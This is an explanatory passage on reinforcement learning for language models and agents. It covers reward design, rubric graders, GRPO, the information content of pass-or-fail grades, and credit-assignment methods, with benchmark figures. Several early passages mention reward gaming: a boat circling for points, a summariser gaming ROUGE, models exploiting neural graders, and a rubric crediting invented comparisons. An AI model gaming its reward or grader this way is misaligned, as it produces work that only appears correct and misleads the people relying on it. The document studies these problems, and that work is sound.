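If the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either clip. If A's total is 2 higher, the person should pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Nobody has to assign numbers to individual states, the step most participants got wrong in Hungry Thirsty. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped its boat from circling.

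The method can capture only what people notice. In the BIRD study, the two raters' judgements correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 for caring for a patient. One likely reason is that force is hard to see on video, so a person comparing clips could easily prefer the robot that presses too hard.

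The learned reward is also least reliable for behaviour unlike that in the clips, and an agent seeking higher rewards may move towards such behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the conference version of Skalse and colleagues' paper on hackable proxies, concludes that learned rewards are perhaps best treated as aids to learning rather than as specifications to optimise.

Another approach keeps the handwritten reward but relies on it less. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In a new situation, the agent considers several goals that would explain the reward and avoids actions that could be bad under some of them. Hungry Thirsty supports this view, since many rewards that were correct for adjacent corners were wrong for opposite ones.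 The method reduced harmful side effects in the researchers' tests, but an agent that avoids everything its designer did not consider may also miss good options.

### Grading open-ended work

Some tasks are verifiable, which means a program can check the result, such as whether a proof is valid or whether software passes its tests. The check can then serve as the reward. Whether a summary is clear or a research paper is worth publishing can't be checked in the same way.

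Designers have tried simple measures instead. Irpan describes a 2017 Salesforce project that trained a model to summarise articles, using a reward based on ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one. The model got the highest ROUGE score of those tested, but its summaries contained disconnected fragments, and the team chose a different model.

A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, and a grader, often another language model, awards points for each. For example, a rubric for a research paper might give two points for a clear hypothesis, two for a comparison with earlier methods and one for discussing limitations. Rubrics are more flexible because a designer can write different criteria for each task, and they give the model more information than a single overall mark.

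But a rubric is also a weighted sum of separate items, like the driving rewards, so it can have the same faults. A paper with an invented comparison would earn full marks under this rubric unless the grader checked the data. If two criteria reward thoroughness, the model may learn to write too much. Adding a criterion for each new fault repeats the trial and error of ordinary reward design.

The grader can also be wrong. RDA, one of the systems in BIRD, works much like a rubric. It divides a task into parts and has a model judge from video frames how well the robot has completed them. RDA did not need the benchmark's score, but its results were less consistent on the patient-care and humanoid tasks, where success is harder to see. The researchers recommend giving such graders the measurements they need, such as speed when the task is to run. A grader of research papers would need access to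 the data and code.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and note its rapid progress where success is easy to check. But when they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

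They do not attribute this gap to reward design, and open-ended research is also longer and less clearly defined than most verifiable tasks. Better rewards could still plausibly explain part of the gap, because a proof checker can judge millions of attempts cheaply and almost without error, while expert reviewers are slow, expensive and sometimes disagree.

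## Language models: how much one graded attempt teaches

A proof checker or a set of software tests usually returns only a pass or a fail. This grade contains very little information, even though a language model may write tens of thousands of words to receive it. Developers have still used such grades to train models that solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, and researchers disagree about how much the lack of information matters.

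### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and GRPO

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The company DeepSeek further trained a pre-trained model with reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

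Each token the model writes is an action, and one complete response is an episode. The model reasons at length before giving its final answer, and the main reward depends only on whether that answer is correct. A simple rule compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, and tests check a program. The model also earns a reward for using the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade these tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in large training runs.

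The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy gradient. PPO usually relies on a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. If G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. The update applies this advantage to every token in the attempt. GRPO also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update and penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

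Suppose that one of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The successful attempt then has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If half the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶, which is about 85% when p is 1%. DeepSeek trained on 32 questions at a time, so if every question had a 1% pass rate, the model would learn something about getting the answer right from fewer than five of them on average.

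R1-Zero started higher, initially solving 15.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. At that pass rate, all 16 attempts in a group fail only 7% of the time. After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, it solved 77.9%. This training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

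In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), one version of the model Qwen3-8B had been prepared for the task by supervised training. It produced the target behaviour in 42.8% of attempts before reinforcement learning began, and it improved quickly. Two other versions started at 0.0% and never produced the target during training, so their reward stayed flat.

### At most one bit per attempt

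A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is much more likely, hearing it is less of a surprise and conveys less. On average, a pass-or-fail grade for an attempt with pass rate p therefore carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares this with supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer and gains −log₂ p bits. To keep the comparison simple, he assumes that the answer is a single token.

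| Pass rate | Pass-or-fail grade, at most | Seeing the correct answer | Groups of 16 that all get the same grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0002 bits | 16.6 bits | 99.98% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 85% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 19% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits | 85% |

Patel gives the example of completing the sentence "The sky is". In supervised learning, the model sees that the next word is "blue" and adjusts towards it. In reinforcement learning, an untrained model would make something like 100,000 wrong guesses, learning from each only that it was wrong. Learning is also erratic when the pass rate is low, because most batches contain no successes and the occasional batch that contains one causes a sudden large update.

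In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token of pre-training text offers a model up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits for most of training. A reasoning model writes more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a grade, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, so the model gets less than 0.000001 bits per token. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

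Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. He adds that a grader giving partial credit can convey more than one bit, though the model can probably use only a few more. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

Ord expects the shortage of information to make progress narrower. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so larger models gained abilities that surprised even their developers. He predicts that reinforcement learning will keep producing deep skills in the areas developers train on, with fewer gains elsewhere.

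### Bits, computation and attempts

The number of bits per token does not determine how much computation each bit requires or how many attempts a model needs to learn a skill. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and has a pass rate of 1%. Each bit requires at least 124,000 tokens. If the pass rate rises to 50% with the same algorithm and attempt length, the minimum falls to 10,000 tokens per bit.

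The number of attempts also depends on how many bits the skill requires. Suppose the model knows 100 approaches to a type of problem and uses each equally often, but only one works. Identifying that approach takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. At 0.08 bits per attempt, that takes about 80 attempts, or 800,000 tokens. Two or three tokens of pre-training text contain about as many bits, but hardly any of that information is about which approach works.

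A model that chose tokens at random would almost never find the right answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of just ten tokens. Pre-training removes nearly all of this search by teaching the model the language and the facts, which gives it a reasonable chance of success. The few bits from grades then only have to adjust which of its existing abilities the model uses. An Atari agent that starts with a random network must learn everything from the game.

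Patel accepts part of this reply. He points out that internet text is only indirectly about performing useful tasks and seldom shows how a model could correct its own mistakes. The bits from reinforcement learning are therefore unusually valuable, but he objects that they become available only once the pass rate is high enough.

Ord's gap in bits per token therefore holds as a limit on policy gradients with pass-or-fail rewards, but it does not mean that learning a skill this way takes a million times as much computation. If it did, R1-Zero's large gain from 3.75% of the pre-training computation would be hard to explain.

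### How small the changes can be

If grades contain so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns from them in very few parameters. This is easy to test with LoRA, a method that freezes the original network and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix W, the model uses W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin, trained matrices. The rank is the number of columns in B, so rank 1 gives the smallest ordinary adapter.

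*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that rank-1 adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. If each attempt gives at most one bit of reward, the total was at most about 320,000 bits, while the adapter had 3 million parameters. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

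The one-bit limit follows from the form of the policy gradient. Each update multiplies the advantage by a direction that depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so only the advantage brings in new information about the reward. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that also trains a world model can learn from everything it observes during an attempt.

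In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter much further by training a few numbers that control fixed random changes throughout the network. They tested a 7.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
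| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 attempts. The 13 parameters take up only 26 bytes, so all those grades together could change the model by at most 208 bits. This is strong evidence that the model needed only a small adjustment, but weaker evidence that it learned to reason. In another comparison in the paper, with a different test set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K without this training, so part of the 15-point gain may have come from answering in the expected format. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

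Training an adapter with 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics tests of varying difficulty from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training the whole model raised it to 55.2%, so the adapter gave about two-thirds of the gain.

The researchers suggest that supervised training needs larger updates because it has to reproduce every token of a demonstration, including wording irrelevant to the problem. Rewards separate the useful features from the rest, because only the useful ones correlate with success over many attempts. The researchers acknowledge that their demonstrations did not come from the model being trained, and that training on the model's own answers might give different results.

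Other work also finds that small changes are enough. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* describes a method that learns only which weights to keep and which to set to zero. With larger models, it comes close to the performance of full GRPO training. *Structure Over Scale* reports that adding capacity by raising an adapter's rank past a threshold made GRPO training collapse at moderate batch sizes, and links the collapse to sparse pass-or-fail rewards.

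### What each kind of training stores

An adapter's size sets only an upper limit on what it can store. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much one actually stored. They trained the same adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, either with supervised training on demonstrations or with GRPO, and both methods reached about 94% accuracy. They then measured how much better the model predicted its training answers than comparable new ones. After correcting for differences in difficulty, they found that supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples and GRPO about 57.

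In a second task, Tan and colleagues planted secrets, such as random two-digit codes, that the model could learn only from the training answers. With supervised training, the model stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit codes. With GRPO, it stored none. Even when a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 attempts matched it.

Despite the one-bit limit, GRPO can store many bits of an answer that the model already produces often, because a correct attempt contains the whole answer. It is very hard to use GRPO to teach an answer that the model rarely or never produces. The experiments covered one small model and two artificial tasks, but the result for secrets follows directly from how GRPO works.

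The paper's measurements also weaken Ord's check on his pre-training figure. He assumed that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, each holding about 30 bits, and that it trained on 10 trillion tokens, so it could store 3 bits per token. Tan and colleagues found that full training of a small model stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only about 0.4 bits per token. The gap with reinforcement learning would still be several thousandfold for attempts of 10,000 tokens.

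### Gains after demonstrations

Developers usually train a model on demonstrations before they use reinforcement learning, so comparing the final model with the original exaggerates what the rewards contributed. Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured the two stages separately in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to diagnose faults in AI training runs, and a program graded its answers with partial credit. The table gives average scores out of 1.

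| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| 1,200 demonstrations | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the task types the researchers had chosen in advance for the main test, GRPO after demonstrations added 0.22 percentage points on hard tasks, which could be due to chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar forms, which was barely statistically significant.

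The model's remaining mistakes were mostly systematic. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it had not mastered, all three test attempts earned the same score. Partial credit does not help GRPO if every attempt earns the same amount, because the advantages are still zero.

The demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that generated the tasks, and most developers can't get demonstrations that good. The reinforcement learning run was also short, with 60 steps of 128 attempts each. That is 7,680 attempts, about one seven-hundredth of R1-Zero's total. The experiment shows that good demonstrations can leave little for a short run to add, but it doesn't show what a long run would achieve.

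### Narrower or broader abilities

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on Ord's forecast. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped Qwen with programming but did not help it on every task. Training on demonstrations usually caused wider losses. Gains outside the training area do occur, but they are unreliable, as Ord expected.

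Another way to test breadth is to give a model many attempts. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 1%, but with 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the pass rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the rate on the other to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% while Pass@1024 falls to 50%.

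Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. But training Qwen on mathematics raised its Pass@1 on BoxNet, a planning task, from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Reinforcement learning can therefore widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves.

They also compared the methods that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods may not have been new to the model, because a method it used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Making a rare method common is still useful to someone who wants an answer on the first attempt.

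### Does more computation help?

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares using more computation for reinforcement learning with using more to let a finished model write longer answers, which is called inference scaling. In OpenAI's charts for its model o1, 100 times as much inference computation raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning computation raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning computation. A later chart that included the model o3 showed a similar trend.

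Ord argues that developers could afford such increases only because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected the cheap gains to end after reinforcement learning had been scaled up by another 10 to 100 times.

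The research organisation Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that harder tasks do often need longer outputs, but that the evidence on training is too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure. The estimate relies on slopes from a few charts, and better algorithms can make those slopes steeper. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on the mathematics test FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend.

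Khatri and colleagues offer more detailed evidence, from experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours. They describe the pass rate after computation C by the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is its ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model accurately predicted the next 50,000.

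With a fixed method and fixed data, more computation cannot raise the pass rate above A, but a better method can raise A. Calculating the final layer's outputs more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other changes, including the order of the training problems, mainly affected how quickly the pass rate approached A. These results support Ord's view that extending a run brings diminishing returns, but they also show why the slope in one company's charts is a poor guide to later methods. None of this evidence includes the models of late 2026.

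### Choosing questions and weighting successes

The simplest way to learn more from each attempt is to choose questions of medium difficulty. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 50% increases the maximum information per attempt about twelvefold. Patel notes that self-play, which OpenAI Five used, automatically keeps the pass rate near 50%. For language models, developers can start with easier questions and move to harder ones as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues leave out groups of attempts that all earned the same reward.

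This does not help with the last stage of learning. A company that needs a model to succeed 99.9% of the time has to train it on tasks it already does well, where nearly every grade is a pass.

Policy gradients also give hard questions too little weight. If a question has pass rate p, a basic policy gradient without a baseline gives it an expected update of p∇ ln p, while supervised learning gives it ∇ ln p. A question with a 1% pass rate gets one-hundredth of the weight it would get in supervised learning. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the factor from p to √(p/(1 − p)), which is about one-tenth at a 1% pass rate.

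*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) gives more weight to unlikely actions that turn out well and less to unlikely actions that turn out badly. In one test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits using only feedback on whether each guess was right. The new weighting closed about half the gap between the ordinary method and a network trained on the correct labels. Taking more samples per image did not give the ordinary method the same benefit. The tests used small networks and simulated robots, so the benefit for large language models is still uncertain.

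### A teacher for every token

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning with playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won. Watching a grandmaster provides many good moves, but in positions that a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation combines the advantages of both. The student model writes its own attempt, and a stronger teacher model assesses every token. A token's score is

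ln π_teacher(token) − ln π_student(token),

so the student learns to avoid tokens that it finds much more likely than the teacher does.

McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a student model reached 70% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. But the method needs a better model that has already been trained to serve as the teacher, so it is more useful for copying an ability with less compute than for creating a new one. *On Policy Distillation* (2026) also summarises research that found the token-by-token comparison surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

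### Learning from error messages

A failed attempt often produces information beyond its grade. If a program crashes, the error message may show the line and the cause. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who learns a great deal from running a company, but very little of that comes from whether the company succeeded.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a method called SDPO that uses such messages without a stronger teacher. It works as follows:

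1. The model attempts a task and receives text feedback, such as an error message.
2. The same model reads the feedback and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the attempt.
3. Training moves the model's original predictions towards these better-informed ones.

If the message points to a mistake in line 12, the model's predictions should change most around that line, whereas GRPO would lower the probability of the whole program. On difficult pass-or-fail tasks, SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution. SDPO can also use a successful attempt as feedback on the failed ones, so it helps even when the grader returns only pass or fail.

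*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a related approach. The model reads a critique of its first attempt and tries again. The second attempt is often correct, and training teaches the model to produce the improved answer on the first attempt. The model can therefore learn from questions it almost never solves unaided, if a critique is enough for it to correct its answer.

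These methods depend on the model's ability to use the feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that SDPO's teacher relies on its existing ability to interpret the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states more generally that the model must do better on the real task with feedback than without it. If a model misreads an error message and becomes confident in the wrong correction, training will teach it that mistake token by token.

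## Language agents: sharing one result among many steps

A language agent alternates between writing and acting. It might search the web, run a program or click a button, then read the result and decide what to do next. Each round is a turn, or step, and one attempt can take dozens. Developers often give the whole attempt a single grade, so the training algorithm has to determine which steps led to that grade.

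### A purchase that fails at step nine

Suppose an agent has to buy a blue cotton shirt in size medium. It searches, compares products, opens the right one and selects blue in eight sensible steps. It then selects large at step nine, clicks "buy" at step ten and receives a reward of 0.

The agent makes eight attempts at this task, and half of them succeed. GRPO then gives every token of a successful attempt an advantage of 1 and every token of a failed one an advantage of −1. In a failed attempt, the eight good steps therefore get the same penalty as the step that chose the wrong size.

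This would not matter if all eight attempts began with the same eight steps. Those steps would receive 1 four times and −1 four times, which cancels out, so training would change only the choice of size. But real attempts also differ in their earlier steps. Suppose the agent sorts the results by price in two of the eight attempts, and this has no effect on its success. There is a 3 in 14 chance that both attempts fail, and the same chance that both succeed. Training will therefore push clearly for or against a step that doesn't matter in 43% of groups. An attempt with dozens of steps contains many such coincidences.

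### Why agents are harder than a chain of reasoning

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and explains why it is harder for agents than for reasoning models.

Researchers can cut a chain of reasoning at any point and let the model finish it many times to see how often it succeeds from there. This is harder with an agent, because a web page may have changed and resetting a test environment can take minutes. A program or a person can often check a line of algebra in isolation, whereas the value of a search query depends on what it returns. The agent also sees only part of its environment, so a sensible step can fail for reasons that never appear in the transcript, such as a server fault. Steps also differ greatly in importance, since choosing the wrong tool can ruin an attempt but clumsy formatting rarely does.

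Attempts can also be much longer, as Zhang's figures show.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld and WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

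Most of the methods below were developed on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, such as heating or cleaning an object, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. An attempt at a task in either benchmark contains no more text than an attempt at a hard mathematics problem.

### Comparing attempts from the same page

A method called GiGPO looks for moments when several attempts reached exactly the same page and compares what happened next. If all eight shirt attempts reached the same size menu, those that chose medium succeeded and those that chose large failed, so the difference shows up at the right step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this with a method called GACA:

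1. Run eight attempts at a task and calculate an advantage A_E for each whole attempt, much as GRPO does.
2. Group the steps at which the agent saw an identical page. Within each group, compare the discounted rewards that followed, which gives each step its own advantage A_S.
3. Measure how improbable the model found its own response at each step, and divide by the average for the attempt to get a score c.
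4. Set λ = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1, and train on (1 − λ)A_E + λA_S.

GACA relies more on the local comparison when a response is surprising, because a surprising response is more likely to be a real decision. In tests on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 85.9% with whole-attempt credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone, 93.1% with the best fixed mixture and 96.9% with GACA. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the steps of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%.

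Step-level credit is not enough on its own because it still depends on chance in later steps. For example, the credit GiGPO assigns to sorting products by price depends on whether the agent later bought the right size.

### Critics that predict success

A learned critic can reduce this dependence by estimating how promising each situation is. PPO already uses one, but Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, found that it is least reliable far from the end of a task, where agents need it most. They stopped attempts partway, sampled several possible next actions and played each one out repeatedly to see which was better. When the end was still far off, PPO's critic ranked pairs of actions little better than chance.

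Their method, SCALE, trains the critic to predict success directly:

1. At each step, the critic reads the history so far and predicts both the return and the probability p that the task will succeed.
2. The change in p after an action is that action's immediate credit. At the end of the attempt, p is set to the actual result, 1 or 0.
3. Each action also receives a share of the later changes, which shrinks with distance.
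4. SCALE multiplies this credit by a reliability weight between 0 and 1 and adds it to PPO's ordinary advantage.

If p is 0.5 at the size menu and 0.05 after the agent selects large, that step gets an immediate credit of −0.45, while the eight good steps get little blame. The idea is similar to RUDDER's, but adds a reliability weight to guard against poor predictions. When half the attempts succeed, a critic that always predicts 50% has a mean squared error of 0.25 and gets a weight of 0. A critic with a mean squared error of 0.10 and no overall bias scores 0.6 on each of SCALE's two reliability measures, which multiply to give a weight of 0.36.

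### Rewards for single steps

A process reward model is a network that grades each step of a solution. Researchers once needed people to label the steps used to train it, but a method called Math-Shepherd produces the labels automatically. It stops a solution after each step, has a model finish it several times, and labels the step as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. The process reward model then learns to predict these labels, and its predictions serve as rewards.

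An agent has to run the environment again for every continuation. AgentPRM avoids these reruns by training its grader with temporal-difference learning on attempts already collected. According to Zhang, this method needed about an eighth as many samples as the version that used repeated continuations.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, have the agent write a short assessment of its own progress before each action. A positive assessment earns a reward of 0.1, a negative one −0.1 and a neutral one 0. The researchers ignore these rewards for the first 40 training updates, phase them in over the next 10, and phase them out between updates 70 and 80.

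With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised success on WebShop from 71.9% under GRPO to 78.1%. But writing the assessments without rewarding them gave 77.3%, so most of the gain came from the model reviewing its progress before it acted. The rewards mattered more on ALFWorld, where the assessments alone raised success from 86.7% to 91.4% and adding the rewards raised it to 96.9%. The method sums the step rewards into one total per attempt, so every step in an attempt still receives the same advantage.

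### Looking back from a success

Classical hindsight methods ask how much more likely an action looks once the result is known. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the language model itself to estimate this, in a method called HCAPO:

1. After an attempt, put the successful outcome into the model's prompt.
2. Have the model calculate how probable each action now looks, without writing anything new.
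3. Divide each action's score by the average score for the attempt, and limit the ratio to a fixed range.
4. Multiply the attempt's discounted reward by this ratio, compare the results across the group, and add them to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts, drop any negative corrections.

HCAPO can distinguish between steps only in successful attempts. In the failed shirt purchase, the reward is 0, and any ratio times 0 is 0, so the eight good steps and the wrong choice of size again get the same credit.

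Step 3 also departs from the theory, which divides by the action's probability before the outcome was known. HCAPO divides by the average score in the attempt instead. Suppose a routine click has a probability of 0.95 with or without hindsight, while a clever search rises from 0.2 to 0.6 with hindsight. The correct ratios are 1 for the click and 3 for the search. If the average score is 0.8, HCAPO calculates 1.19 and 0.75, and so ranks the click above the search. Some of HCAPO's benefit may therefore come from favouring steps the model is confident about. Its agents did become more direct, taking about 5.8 steps per WebShop attempt compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

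Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid both problems. If each action always has the same result and success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule gives

ratio = P(success from the next state) / P(success from the current state).

At the size menu, where half the attempts succeed, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for medium and 0 for large. GraphHCA estimates these probabilities by merging all the attempts into one map, where identical pages become a single point. A successful end has a value of 1 and a failed end has a value of 0. Every other point has a value of 0.95 times the average value of the points that followed it, weighted by how often the agent went to each. The credit for a step is the logarithm of the ratio, with very small values cut off at 0.01.

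This works for failed attempts too, because each of the eight good steps leads to a page with a similar chance of success to the one before. However, GraphHCA then rescales the credits at each page to a standard spread. Sorting by price adds only one step, but after rescaling it can receive as large a penalty as choosing the wrong size.

### Turning points the model cites itself

Identical pages are rarer on the open web, where two agents may find the same fact with different searches. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, have the model identify the important turns as it works:

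1. When the history grows too long, the model replaces it with a summary and cites the turns that supplied critical evidence.
2. The algorithm matches cited turns across attempts, for instance when two searches returned largely the same documents.
3. In a successful attempt, cited turns receive extra credit. The bonus is larger if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cited a matching turn, and it disappears if any failed attempt did.
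4. In a failed attempt, a cited turn receives a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cited a match.

The comparison in steps 2 to 4 stops the model from gaining credit by citing everything. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to search too much and did not learn to settle on an answer.

### Results on household tasks and shopping

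The table gives success rates in percent, first for GRPO and then for each method, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 72.8 → 87.0 | 77.6 → 91.4 | 56.8 → 68.5 | 66.1 → 73.8 | 8.3% of training time |
| GACA | 72.8 → 96.9 | 77.6 → 98.2 | 56.8 → 81.0 | 66.1 → 83.6 | 0.02% |
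| GraphHCA | 71.1 → 95.7 | 73.4 → 96.9 | 64.1 → 81.3 | 75.4 → 82.4 | 0.06% |
| SCALE | 72.8 → 93.4 | 77.6 → 97.4 | 56.8 → 78.1 | 66.1 → 83.8 | Total time close to GRPO's |

All four methods beat GRPO by a wide margin with little overhead, and the gains are too large and consistent to be due to chance. GraphHCA's lead over the best earlier method was largest on the two ALFWorld task types with the longest horizons.

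The table can't show which method is best. With the 7B model on WebShop, GiGPO scores 72.8% in the HCAPO paper, 75.2% in the GACA paper and 82.0% in the GraphHCA paper. That 9-point spread is larger than most claimed improvements over GiGPO, and GraphHCA's lead over GiGPO in that test is 0.4 points. Several GRPO scores are also quoted from earlier work, so differences in software or training length may account for part of the gains. GACA's 1.5B result on ALFWorld comes from the best checkpoint in a run of 300 updates. After 150 updates, when GraphHCA's training ended, GACA had reached 92.2%.

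Zhang declined to rank methods across papers for this reason. In a sample of 27 papers on agents, only nine reported repeated training runs.

### Results on search tasks

On seven sets of questions that require a search engine, HCAPO averaged 48.3% with a 7B model, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO and 38.5% for Search-R1, an earlier method.

Yin and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, a harder test in which their agents took nearly 40 turns per question.

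| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| GiGPO | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| SUPO (summaries, equal credit for all turns) | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| ECHO (keeps and credits selected turns) | 32.1% | 41.4% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |

SUPO is the fairest comparison, because it also summarises long histories but does not single out turns. Self-Credit beats it by 8.5 points with the smaller model and 10.1 with the larger one. The test has only 83 questions, so these leads, averaged over three runs, amount to seven or eight questions.

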